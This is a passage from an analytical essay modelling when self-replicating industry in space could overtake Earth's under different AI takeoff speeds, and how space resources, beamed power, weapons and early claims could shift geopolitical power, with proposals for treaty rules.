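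The lunar studies complete only part of this exercise. NASA's team defined a machine in some detail, but neither that team nor Metzger and colleagues asked how long a million expert AI engineers would take to perfect one. Such engineers could presumably finish the drawings quickly, but unless they trusted faster tests on Earth, they would need eight years on the Moon to confirm that a furnace could survive a hundred lunar nights.

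In July 2024, will_aldred (2024) posted a related question on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions: *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?* Forecasters thought this very unlikely, giving it a 1% chance late that year (37 people) and 0.3% by about November 2025 (46 people).

The forecast may reflect expectations about growth on Earth more than views about engineering in space. In companion questions, Metaculus users expected the world to use about 422,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year five years after AGI, an average of 48 TW and only two and a half times present use. They also expected real economic growth of 7.4% a year by then, at which rate output takes nearly ten years to double. So most of them were imagining a world without an industrial explosion, where nobody would expect a Dyson swarm. We can't tell from the forecast how likely they would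 consider a swarm if robots were doubling industry every year.

The forecast also comes from only 46 people, and a site like this gives them little reason to work out whether a remote possibility deserves 0.3% or 3%. The questions in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) are generally conditional on AGI not having caused human extinction, so that risk shouldn't explain the low number. A Dyson swarm is much harder to build than a working lunar factory, so a low forecast for the swarm is compatible with a decent chance of the factory.

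### Tests that would narrow the range

Engineers could run the most useful test on Earth. They could put a small automated factory in a sealed building, supply it with imitation lunar soil and electricity, and weigh everything else brought in while it worked on a copy of itself. This would measure closure and copying time, which existing studies mostly assume. Factories already come close to copying themselves, but only in assembly. Metzger describes a Fanuc plant in Japan where robots build about 50 robots a day and can run unattended for up to 30 days, but suppliers elsewhere make many of the parts.

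Operators who ran a single metal refinery on the Moon for a year would learn how much imported chemical it lost per tonne, how well it restarted after each lunar night, and how often it needed a repair that no robot could manage. A machine that made solar cells from lunar material would settle the disagreement between Shubov and Metzger. If it failed, power equipment would still have to be imported.

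Answers about equipment launched from Earth should come sooner, because SpaceX is already trying to fly the same Starship repeatedly. Regulators would also have to allow many more flights. Forethought estimates that the limit of 145 Starship launches a year would have to rise at least 35-fold before orbit could hold a substantial share of the world's computing. Even 5,000 launches a year, each carrying a full load to low orbit, would land fewer than 200,000 tonnes a year on the Moon. How much industry this equipment could support would depend on the result of the sealed-building test.

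## When space would overtake Earth under slow, medium and fast takeoff

The doubling times, ceilings and starting sizes together give a rough date for the crossover, when industry in space has more usable power than industry on Earth. The date is very uncertain because nobody has measured how fast machines could copy themselves in either place. The order of events is more predictable, and on most assumptions industry on Earth stops growing years before industry in space catches up with it.

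### The formula

Suppose Earth starts with capacity E₀ and doubles every Tₑ years until it reaches a ceiling C. Space starts L years later from a seed of capacity S₀, which doubles every Tₛ years. After t years, the two capacities are

Earth: E₀ × 2^(t/Tₑ), up to a maximum of C

Space: S₀ × 2^((t − L)/Tₛ), from year L onwards

Year zero is when automated industry on Earth begins growing at its full rate, which could be several years after AI becomes able to run it.

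Without a ceiling, the crossover comes when the two expressions are equal. If the seed starts n doublings behind Earth, so that n = log₂(E₀/S₀), this happens at

t = (n × Tₛ + L) / (1 − Tₛ/Tₑ)

The numerator is the time space industry needs to reach Earth's original size. Dividing by the denominator lengthens that time to account for Earth's growth in the meantime. If both double at the same rate, the denominator is zero and space never catches up.

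If Earth reaches its ceiling first, space has a fixed target:

t = L + Tₛ × log₂(C/S₀)

Earth's doubling time doesn't appear in this second formula. Once Earth has stopped growing, it no longer matters how quickly it got there.

The cases below start with 19 TW on Earth, the present level, and a seed of 1 GW in space. Earth's ceiling is 6,000 TW, roughly what Binder's solar film would generate if it covered all the land on Earth. Earth needs 8.3 doublings to reach that ceiling, and space needs 22.5 to reach the same level. Even if growth in space starts without delay, space would have to double about 2.7 times as fast as Earth to overtake it before Earth reaches its ceiling.

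Suppose industry in space doubles every six months after a two-year delay, while industry on Earth doubles every year. Without a ceiling on Earth's growth, the formula puts the crossover in year 18, when Earth would be using 33 times as much power as all the sunlight that strikes it. Sunlight could not supply that much, and any other source would have overheated the planet long before. With the ceiling, the crossover comes in year 13, five years after industry on Earth stops growing.

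### Three speeds

People who expect AI to transform the economy fall into two main camps, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. One expects AI to improve its own software so quickly that an intelligence explosion takes 3 to 12 months, with industry accelerating afterwards. The other thinks chips and robots matter more and expects a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

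The three cases in the table cover a wide range of industrial growth rates. In each case, industry doubles as fast in space as on Earth, since the studies of lunar factories give no reason to expect the same machines to copy themselves faster on the Moon.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, Earth and space | 2 years | 1 year | 1 month |
| Delay before space starts | 5 years | 2 years | 1 year |
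| Earth reaches its ceiling | Year 16.6 | Year 8.3 | Year 0.7 |
| Capacity in space at that point | 56 GW | 79 GW | None |
| Crossover | Year 50 | Year 24.5 | Year 2.9 |

In the medium case, Earth has about 76,000 times as much power as space when Earth stops growing, and space needs another 16 years to catch up. If Earth and space have the same doubling time, this wait is always the delay plus the time space takes to double 14.2 times, however high Earth's ceiling is.

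Faster growth brings both dates forward, but each year of delay then sets space back by more doublings. A five-year delay sets it back two and a half doublings in the slow case, a two-year delay sets it back two in the medium case, and a one-year delay sets it back twelve in the fast case. To overtake Earth while Earth was still growing, space would have to double 3.9 times as fast as Earth in the slow case and 3.6 times as fast in the medium case. In the fast case, no growth rate would be high enough, because Earth reaches its ceiling about four months before the seed starts work.

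Growth could be slower than in the slow case. 80,000 Hours cites an Epoch AI model in which general-purpose robots costing less than $10,000 would raise growth to 30% a year, doubling output every 2.6 years. With a five-year delay, space would then overtake Earth in about year 64. The fast case is close to the limit that Binder calculated for energy systems using far better technology than today's, so it assumes that AI has already invented that technology and that the rest of the economy can grow as fast.

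All three cases assume starting conditions that favor space. A gigawatt of factories built to NASA's 1980 lunar design would weigh about 59,000 tonnes, and landing them on the Moon would take nearly 1,600 Starship loads. The delays may also be too short. In finnmurphyirl's *Forecast 2050*, Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, expects companies to start using the resources of the Moon and then the asteroids in 20 to 30 years. A delay of 25 years would move the medium crossover to between year 47 and year 48. AI that could do the engineering would presumably shorten Johnston's timetable, but nobody has shown that two years would be enough.

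### What moves the answer

The next table changes one assumption of the medium case at a time.

| Change to the medium case | Earth stops growing, year | Crossover, year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 24.5 |
| Earth doubles every two years | 16.6 | 24.5 |
| Space doubles every two years | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Space doubles every seven and a half months | 8.3 | 16.1 |
| The seed is a single 100-tonne NASA factory | 8.3 | 33.7 |
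| Earth sends a 6 TW seed when it stops growing | 8.3 | 18.3 |
| Space starts after ten years | 8.3 | 32.5 |
| Earth's ceiling is 510 TW | 4.7 | 21.0 |
| Earth's ceiling is 190 TW | 3.3 | 19.5 |
| Growth accelerates in both places | 4.1 | 7.4 |

The crossover date depends most on the doubling time of industry in space, which the formula multiplies by 22.5. Adding one month to that doubling time delays the crossover by nearly two years. Earth's doubling time affects the date only if it is longer than about three years, because otherwise Earth reaches its ceiling before industry in space catches up.

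The size of the seed matters much less than how fast space industry grows, because doubling the seed saves only one doubling. If space doubled every six months instead of every year, the crossover would come 11 years earlier. The seed would have to be nearly 2,500 times larger to save as much time.

Earth could send a seed that large only after growing a great deal itself. A seed of 6 TW would be 0.1% of Earth's capacity at the ceiling and would need only ten doublings to catch up. Built to NASA's design, it would weigh about 350 million tonnes and need more than nine million Starship launches. The launch fuel would contain less energy than Earth then generated in a day, so building and flying the rockets would be harder than supplying the energy. The table assumes that the whole seed arrives at once, and each year spent shipping it would delay the overtaking by up to a year.

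A project that sent 1 GW in year two would have only 79 GW when the much larger seed arrived. A small early seed therefore gives little protection against a rival that waits, grows on Earth and sends far more, unless the first project can stop the rival from launching.

Lowering Earth's ceiling brings the crossover forward only modestly, because halving the ceiling means space needs just one fewer doubling to overtake Earth. At a ceiling of 510 TW, which would add 1 watt of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, the crossover comes three and a half years earlier than in the medium case. If politics stopped growth at 190 TW, it would come five years earlier. If growth on Earth never began, space would still need until about year 16 to match the present economy. These estimates assume that whatever stops growth on Earth does not affect the factories and launch sites that supply space.

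If politics slowed Earth's growth, rather than a fixed ceiling stopping it, space could overtake Earth while Earth was still growing. If governments held Earth to one doubling a decade but let industry in space double every year, space would pass Earth in year 18, when Earth had reached 66 TW. Overtaking a growing Earth requires space to grow much faster, and rules that apply on the ground but not in orbit seem a likelier cause of that difference than better machines in space.

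### If growth accelerates

The constant doubling times are probably wrong in the long run, since experience should shorten them. *The industrial explosion* estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. The last row of the table assumes three doublings of the number of robots for each doubling of their growth rate, with no doubling of the number taking less than a month. Space then overtakes Earth in the eighth year. If it takes five doublings instead of three, space overtakes Earth about two years later.

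Acceleration brings the two dates closer together, from 16 years apart to about three. Industry in space goes through most of its doublings late, when they are quick. It could gain more if machines in space started with all the knowledge already gained in factories on Earth, although some of it, such as how to pour concrete, might not be much use on the Moon.

Waiting times limit how much growth can speed up. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives a simple version of the problem. If machines would grow at a rate a with no delays, and each new machine takes τ years to come into use, the actual growth rate g satisfies

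g = a × e^(−gτ)

If new machines take half a year to arrive and start work, a doubling time that would otherwise be one year rises to about 16 months, and one that would otherwise be one month rises to 3.4 months. Making the machines more productive barely helps in the second case, because most of the time is taken up by waiting for them.

This is a serious problem for the fast case in space, where equipment might have to travel for months. If the monthly figure left out a half-year wait, the fast crossover would move from just under three years to more than seven. Industry on Earth would face waits too, but they would be shorter because its suppliers are closer.

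### What the model leaves out

The formula treats Earth and space as separate economies, but space would depend on shipments from Earth until it could make nearly all its own parts. Once Earth's industry reached its ceiling, it could ship a great deal, although extra shipments would matter less than local growth in space. If Earth followed its 6 TW seed with another 6 TW of equipment every year, the crossover would come only about a year earlier.

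An automated economy would need several years to reach full speed, so growth would not be smooth either. In the simplest calculation in Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, investors build a fully automated sector alongside the ordinary economy. Total output doubles in about five years if 13% of GDP goes into that sector, and in about twelve years if only 0.1% does. Investing 130 times less adds only about seven years, for the same reason that a bigger seed saves so little time in space.

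If takeoff on Earth started slowly, Earth's industry would reach its ceiling later. This wouldn't directly change the crossover date, but it would probably delay the seed, because robots and rockets would be scarce and in demand on Earth. Industry in space would also start slowly. Shubov, for example, allows ten years for setup.

The comparison also uses only watts, the measure that most favours space. Space would overtake Earth later in the capacity to make chips or precision machinery, and might never do so if importing them from Earth remained cheaper than making them in space.

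### How soon year zero might come

Recent AI forecasts are much closer to the fast camp than to the slow one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, sharply shortened its timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

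Their main evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

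A surprise that large means either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high. METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up between 1.3 and 3. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Lifland and colleagues posted their forecast in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

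METR's public tests support the same conclusion without relying on one company's private information. They measure an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), time horizons doubled about every four months in METR's original results, and the update shows some abilities still improving exponentially. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, suggests that the doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. Allowing for uncertainty in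 how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

The update also includes tasks that call for judgement, on which models do worse than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, as Newsroom America also reported. Choosing what to build on the Moon and spotting a bad furnace design early probably depend more on that kind of judgement than on coding.

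Automating AI research early also needn't lead to a fast takeoff. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Research has roughly doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which he thinks rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks. A shortage could still appear later, when AI researchers have far more ideas than they have computing power to test.

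Suppose AI that can do all white-collar work arrives at the end of 2027, and industry takes three more years to reach its full growth rate. Year zero would then be the start of 2031. Industry on Earth would reach its ceiling in 2047 in the slow case, 2039 in the medium case and 2031 in the fast case. Space would overtake Earth in about 2081, 2055 and late 2033, respectively. The AI forecasts affect only the starting date, so the 47 years between the earliest and latest crossover come entirely from assumptions about factories and rockets.

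### Why industry would lag behind software

A company that trains a better AI model can run millions of copies as soon as training ends, but even if somebody perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, making the first few million would take years. *The industrial explosion* gives this as one reason why industrial growth would start later than growth in AI and be slower. Another is that AI research is done entirely on computers and leaves plenty of written records to learn from, whereas data on physical work is expensive to collect.

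The underlying technologies have been improving at different rates. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles in about two years. For robots, they guess a doubling time of one to four years.

During an intelligence explosion, the number of digital workers could grow much faster than industry. According to 80,000 Hours, Davidson's central estimate in March 2025 was that AI might make three years of progress in one year. At that rate, a company that began the year with 10 million digital workers would be able to run about 270 million by the end, while an industry that doubled annually would be only twice as large.

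Those workers would still have to wait for experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts the greatest acceleration in fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and less in fields where experiments are slow or expensive. Developing a factory that can survive lunar nights would clearly require such experiments.

The economists Jones and Tonetti analyse the general problem as one of weak links. When production needs many different tasks, being able to do unlimited amounts of some doesn't make total output unlimited. If design and construction each take half the time needed to build a power station, instant design only doubles the number of stations a team can build in a given time. Any further speed-up has to come from faster construction.

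Money alone doesn't make industry expand as quickly as software, and the power supply for AI is already an example. AI companies spend around $800 billion a year on data centres. According to Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, American AI data centres used about 5 gigawatts in 2025, and forecasters project 50 by 2030, which would be a doubling every 18 months. Horton, who worked in Britain's energy department for eight years, doubts that power companies could sustain this rate into the 2030s without far more investment. By 2035, it would require more electricity than all American customers now buy.

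Some physical growth could come quickly without robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers. They multiply three gains: a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms, and a doubling from office workers moving into manual jobs. This looks optimistic, since existing power stations and steelworks can't produce ten times as much however well people run them. Any such gain would come on Earth, where the workers are, so space industry would start further behind.

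### Slowing AI down

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for companies to improve their models more slowly. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), proposes laws that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next one. He opposes a complete pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026).

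The AI Futures Project has modelled how much time such measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates, which he calls highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
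| 60- to 90-day waiting period | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

For the six-week training delay alone, he estimates that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later.

Delays this short would hardly affect the crossover. If AI arrived five months later and nothing else changed, every date in the medium case would be five months later. Adding a month to the doubling time in space would delay the crossover by more than four times as much. Amodei's proposals also cover AI models, not mines or factories, so industry could still grow as fast as before once it started.

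A much longer slowdown could affect how much industry space starts with, as well as when it starts. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of delay and probably an agreement with China. If rocket companies kept working during those years, they could have larger fleets and perhaps a tested lunar refinery by the time AI was ready to run one. In the medium case, removing the two-year delay would bring the crossover forward by two years, and a seed of 8 GW instead of 1 GW would bring it forward another three. Earth would still reach its ceiling about 11 years before space caught up.

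## When output in space would count as power on Earth

Industry in space could use more energy than industry on Earth without giving its owners power over Earth. If a company ran a million furnaces near Mercury and used everything they made to build more furnaces, it might own most of the industry in the solar system, but no government would yet have a reason to obey it. Its influence would depend on the computing results, manufactured goods, energy or weapons it could send to Earth.

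### Computing

Computing results are the easiest output to send to Earth because they weigh nothing. One of SpaceX's planned AI satellites, averaging 120 kilowatts, could run about 100 chips at 1.2 kilowatts each. If each chip produced 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes per token, the satellite would need to send 3.2 megabits a second, less than streaming a high-definition film requires. Sending AI-generated video would require a much higher data rate.

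An enemy could interfere with the signal. According to Forethought, when Iran jammed Starlink in 2026, more than 80% of the data failed to get through, and SpaceX reduced the loss to about 10% only in some areas. Anti-satellite weapons could remove the advantage altogether, since a data centre in orbit is easier to find and destroy than one on the ground.

Orbit could hold a large share of the world's computing while producing a tiny share of its power. In Forethought's fast scenario, up to 100 gigawatts of computing is running in orbit by the end of 2030, about as much as forecasters expect companies to build on the ground by then. But 100 gigawatts is only 0.5% of the power the world uses now. After matching the ground in computing, orbit would need between seven and eight more doublings to match the world's present power supply, which would take more than seven years at one doubling a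 year.

At $25.6 billion of hardware per gigawatt, the hardware budget for 100 gigawatts of computing would buy about six million of the $425,000 servers in Binder's model. Each server in the model replaces about 130 workers, so the fleet could do the work of 780 million people, though Binder's figure for workers per server is very uncertain.

However, these servers would do the same work in Nevada. If chips are scarcer than rockets by then, as Forethought suspects, each chip in orbit could have been used on the ground instead, and launching chips would change who controls computing more than how much computing there is. SpaceX would gain most, because it owns both the rocket and an AI company. In *Orbital data centers' feasibility gap is a governance risk*, Tokos (2026) urges the United States to take anticompetitive behaviour by major satellite companies seriously.

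Control would also depend on which kind of computing moved to space. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national security institute at the University of Virginia, expects AI training and other large batch jobs to move first because they can tolerate delays. Forethought expects the opposite, because links between satellites are too slow for training. Forethought's argument is stronger for the largest training runs, because signals take only a few milliseconds to travel to and from low orbit, which makes delay a weak reason to keep ordinary requests on the ground. Under either view, batch jobs that split into independent pieces could move early. If the largest training runs stayed on Earth, a company could run most of the world's AI workers from orbit and still depend on data centres on the ground to produce better ones.

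Operators would also have to dispose of old satellites. Burning up a 100-gigawatt fleet would put 30 to 70 times as much aluminium oxide into the upper atmosphere as the large satellite networks that companies now plan. If this turned out to damage the ozone layer, operators might have to move dead satellites to higher orbits, which would take more propellant.

### Goods

Heavy goods are much harder to deliver. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) gives the energy needed to reach low orbit, before any losses, as about 32 megajoules per kilogram. A cargo coming down has to shed the same amount, nearly all of it as heat in the atmosphere. If the world's two billion tonnes of steel a year came from orbit, the heat would be

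2 × 10¹² kg × 32 million joules / 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2 TW

Steel that fell all the way from the Moon would release about twice as much. Either amount is far too small to warm the planet noticeably, so heat wouldn't rule out the trade. But making a kilogram of steel on Earth takes only about 20 megajoules, so moving steelworks into space to reduce the heat released on Earth would increase it.

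The number of landings would also be absurdly high. If each returning ship carried 50 tonnes, more than one would have to land every second.

Goods that take a lot of energy to make and weigh little are better candidates for export to Earth. Smelting a kilogram of aluminium takes about 50 megajoules of electricity, so importing it from low orbit, though not from the Moon, would save Earth some heat. Chips take far more energy per kilogram, but they are among the last things a young industry in space would be able to make. For a long time, then, heavy goods made in space would go mainly to other factories there, and an industry that outproduced all the steelworks on Earth might have almost nothing worth sending to Earth.

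### Beamed energy

A satellite can convert sunlight into a laser or microwave beam and send it to a receiver on the ground. According to Agentic Phenomenology's *Orbital Computation* (2026), the startup Overview Energy agreed in April to supply Meta's data centres with up to 1 gigawatt this way, using infrared lasers.

If half the energy were lost in conversion and beaming, a panel in orbit would still deliver about twice as much as one on the ground. A loss of three-quarters would cancel out the extra sunlight, leaving the owner with the added cost of the launch. Some customers could also move into orbit instead of buying beamed power. A data centre there can use the electricity without beaming losses, so beamed power is best suited to uses that have to stay on Earth, such as trains and steelworks.

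Beaming power from space could help Earth overcome its shortage of land. If the beams were as strong as noon sunlight, about 1,000 watts per square metre, receivers covering 1.9 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico, would take in 1,900 TW. That is enough to warm the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the receivers turned half the beam into electricity, they would supply 950 TW, fifty times the world's present energy supply.

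Heat would force the owner of a larger swarm to use the rest of its power in space. But even a small supply of beamed power could give the owner disproportionate influence, because a country that relied on it for hospitals and railways would have to worry about the owner turning it off.

### Force

Industry in space could also build weapons, and some governments have already begun to arm themselves there. The United States says it will be "combat-ready" in space, and France plans "bodyguard satellites" armed with lasers, according to Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk*.

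Dropping objects from orbit is a poor way to threaten or outdo a nuclear-armed country. An object in low orbit carries 32 megajoules per kilogram, less than eight times the energy of the same weight of TNT. Matching a single 100-kiloton warhead would take about 13,000 tonnes of falling metal, even if no energy were lost on the way down. The owner of a swarm would also probably still have its capital city, people and launch sites on Earth, within reach of a rival's existing missiles. Missile defence could change this, because a country able to stop missiles as they climb might also be able to stop its rivals' rockets from leaving Earth. Militaries are very likely already considering this kind of defence, according to Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*

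A cruder way to shut rivals out of space would be to fill low orbit with debris after leaving Earth. Fin Moorhouse doubts that this would work in *Space Debris and Launch Denial*. Preparations to launch thousands of tonnes of grit would be hard to hide, launch sites are easy to sabotage, and better shielding might let rockets through. Debris sent from the Moon would be harder to stop at its source, but the simplest method would take three to six months, and most of the material would probably miss low orbit.

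So force from space would matter most in space, where it could protect a claim or destroy a rival's equipment. That might decide who gets the rest of the solar system.

### Claiming new resources

In his Forethought essay, Davidson argues that a country could outgrow the rest of the world by taking resources that nobody yet owns. This argument holds even if nothing from space is sent to Earth. He mentions the high seas and patents, but sunlight in space is a far larger resource than either. A country that used a temporary lead to take the whole solar system would control more than 99.9% of the resources within reach.

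Suppose two countries each have 50 units of resources (land, minerals and sunlight), but better technology lets one produce 50% more from every unit. It then has 60% of world output. If its rival later copies the technology, their outputs will be equal. But suppose that before this happens they divide up the solar system in proportion to their economies, and that space contains 1,000 times as many resources as Earth. The leader takes 60,000 units and the rival 40,000. When the rival catches up, the leader still has 60,050 of the 100,100 units, or about 60%, and it will keep that share of output.

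In this case, expansion into space would make a temporary lead permanent without making it larger. It would do the same to the 90% lead that Davidson thinks superexponential growth might produce on Earth, and a permanent 90% would be much more alarming than a permanent 60%.

For 60% to become 90%, the race has to be close to winner-takes-all, and the simplest way for that to happen is a head start. The next table assumes that both economies on Earth have stopped growing. It also assumes that each country sends one seed in proportion to its output and nothing afterwards, and that both industries in space double at the same rate until they have used everything.

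| Head start, in doublings | Larger country's share of space if it starts first | Larger country's share if the smaller starts first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | 86% | 27% |
| 3 | 92% | 16% |
| 6 | 99% | 2% |

The larger country needs a lead of 2.6 doublings to get 90% of space. That lead is more than five years if industry in space doubles every two years, but only eleven weeks if it doubles every month. Whether the race is winner-takes-all therefore depends on how quickly the other country responds compared with how quickly the machines copy themselves.

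The second country could reduce the gap by sending a bigger seed, but the first might occupy the best places. Near the Moon's poles, useful sites are few and typically only a few kilometres across. The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory there, but it lets them run bases and requires visitors to give notice before they arrive, which in practice could keep others away. The first country seems more likely to monopolise the first good mines than sunlight, since a swarm would have to be nearly complete before latecomers ran out of room.

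Davidson leaves open whether other countries would resist. He says they would if they expected the leader to take everything and then dominate them, but they might let it go ahead if it could convincingly promise to respect their sovereignty. A country that controlled nearly all the energy in the solar system could break such a promise, though, so its rivals would want something firmer, such as a share of the resources.

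### A weaker country that goes first

The last column of the table supports Stone's argument that a weaker country could overtake the leader by switching its investment from Earth to space. With a head start of two doublings, the country with 40% of output ends up with 73% of space.

The cost depends mostly on what the leader does. The next table shows what a weaker country would have to spend to match a leader with 60% of world output, if both start at the same time.

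| Weaker country's share of world output | Share of its output needed to match a leader spending 1% | Leader's spending beyond which it can't keep up |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5% | 67% |
| 20% | 3% | 33% |
| 5% | 12% | 8% |
| 1% | 60% | 1.7% |

If the leader treats space as a minor project, a country with 5% of world output can match it by spending 12% of its own. That is a heavy burden, but the United States spent about 40% of its output on the Second World War at the peak. With a head start of three doublings, the country would need to spend only 1.5%.

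If the leader takes the race seriously, it can outspend a country of that size with about 8% of its own output. The weaker country's economy on Earth would also grow more slowly. Suppose it had been reinvesting half its output and doubling every 20 months, as in one of Binder's examples. Moving 12% of its output from factories at home to space would lengthen the doubling time to about 26 months, and after five years its economy would be 40% smaller than it could have been. It would then be more vulnerable on Earth while its industry in space was still small.

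A weaker country would also need rockets. Launching a 1-gigawatt seed built to NASA's 1980 lunar design would cost about $24 billion at $100 per kilogram. Many countries could afford that, although the factory itself would cost more. But the only rocket close to that price belongs to SpaceX, an American company, and the American government could refuse to license the flights. For now, China is the most plausible candidate among weaker countries because it is developing its own heavy rocket, and SpaceX itself is another possibility.

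Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world, though on Earth rather than in space. In his example, the company controls the best AI and has $1 trillion of factories and machines, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's total doubled every month for nine months, it would reach $512 trillion, perhaps before anyone copied its AI. A company could guard its secrets better than a country full of competing firms. Davidson thought doublings that fast were unlikely immediately after AI matched humans, but later came to think them more plausible once AI had rapidly improved its own software. If the total doubled only once a year, the same growth would take nine years, and governments would have plenty of time to step in.

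Stronger rivals would have even longer to respond in space. In the medium case for the crossover, industry in space would need another 16 years to catch up after Earth stopped growing. Throughout that time the weaker country would depend on a small industry that its rivals could attack, and destroying a young factory takes much less equipment than building a bigger one. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* similarly argues that if one actor tried to seal off space, its rivals wouldn't need to send self-sufficient industry of their own, only spacecraft that could stop or delay the leader.

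Rivals might be too busy competing on Earth to respond, as Stone suggests, but a country in the same contest would also have trouble sparing the money. The strategy would probably fail against a determined leading country. It looks best for a country that is only slightly behind, already has cheap rockets, and faces rivals who don't take industry in space seriously.

### Acting on an expected lead

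Governments that expect a swarm to outproduce them may threaten the country building it, join the project or start their own, years before the swarm delivers any useful power. In the medium case, anyone who measured the doubling time of industry in space over its first few years could estimate when it would overtake industry on Earth, nearly two decades in advance.

RAND, an American research organisation that advises the military, has tried to define first-mover advantage in space. It divides first moves into four types, which New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain (RAND 2023)* (2023) lists as investing in a capability, revealing it, manoeuvring and using it. The advantage is how much better a country does by moving first than it would have done by waiting, which depends on how its adversaries respond. An advantage from investing first can be temporary because adversaries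 adapt.

This definition makes going first look less attractive. Suppose the country with 60% of world output went first. It would get 92% of space if nobody interfered, but only 30% if its rivals formed a coalition against it. If waiting would get it 60%, going first gives it a larger expected share only if the chance of no interference is above 48%. A war on Earth would increase the losses and raise that threshold.

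A country could also benefit from being expected to lead. Investors might move their money there, and smaller countries might side with it early in return for a share. Space could therefore affect alliances and military planning soon after transformative AI arrived, even if the crossover were decades away.

That depends on governments believing the forecast, and so far they show little sign of it. Will MacAskill writes in *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) that the people who could negotiate rules for space don't discuss rapid expansion seriously, presumably because they see almost no chance of it happening within 10 to 30 years. They may change their minds quickly once a factory on the Moon has copied itself.

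### Rules before the race

MacAskill wants countries to agree on rules before that happens. One reason is that a temporary lead could become permanent, as Davidson warns. Another is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and early decisions about who gets them could last a very long time. In *How to Make the Future Better* he therefore favours delaying large-scale mining and settlement, to allow time to work out how to divide space fairly.

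The rules could cap how much anyone can own, or require several countries to approve each large claim. Weaker options include voluntary agreements and shared norms. In *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, MacAskill suggests pushing for a reading of the Outer Space Treaty under which "seizers keepers" is clearly illegal. Small additions to new laws might also help, such as a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Few people would object to such a clause today, because nobody is planning to travel that far.

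Some of the rules could take effect only if a particular event happened. One of MacAskill's examples is the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. Countries might accept this more readily than an immediate ban, since they would give up nothing now and none could be sure who would be ahead when the rules took effect.

Much would depend on how they measured the 1%. *Space Debris and Launch Denial* values the private space industry at around $1 trillion, about 0.25% of the world's physical capital, so by that rough comparison it is two doublings short of 1%. Measured in power, 1% of the present world supply is 190 gigawatts, about 1,900 times what Starlink generates. If SpaceX met its goal of adding 100 gigawatts a year, it would pass that level in two years with satellites built entirely on Earth. A trigger meant to detect self-copying industry would work better if it were based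 on the amount of machinery that factories in space had made for themselves.

The trigger would also have to leave enough time to finish an agreement. An industry in space at 1% of the size of Earth's is between six and seven doublings from overtaking it, assuming industry on Earth has stopped growing. That gives more than 13 years of warning if industry in space doubles every two years, nearly seven years if it doubles every year and less than seven months if it doubles every month. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global network of communications satellites, took nine years to get from temporary agreements to permanent ones. MacAskill cites Intelsat as a success because its temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But if industry in space grew too fast to allow that much time, negotiators would have to finish the details before the trigger.

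Cheating is another difficulty. MacAskill argues that rivals could hold each other to slower AI and industrial growth because each would soon notice and could respond if the other sped up. This works well if each violation gains little. But if industry in space doubled every month and cheating went unnoticed for three months, the smaller country in the earlier table would be on course for 84% of space. Inspectors would have to check cargo before launch, because watching factories on an asteroid might reveal cheating too late.

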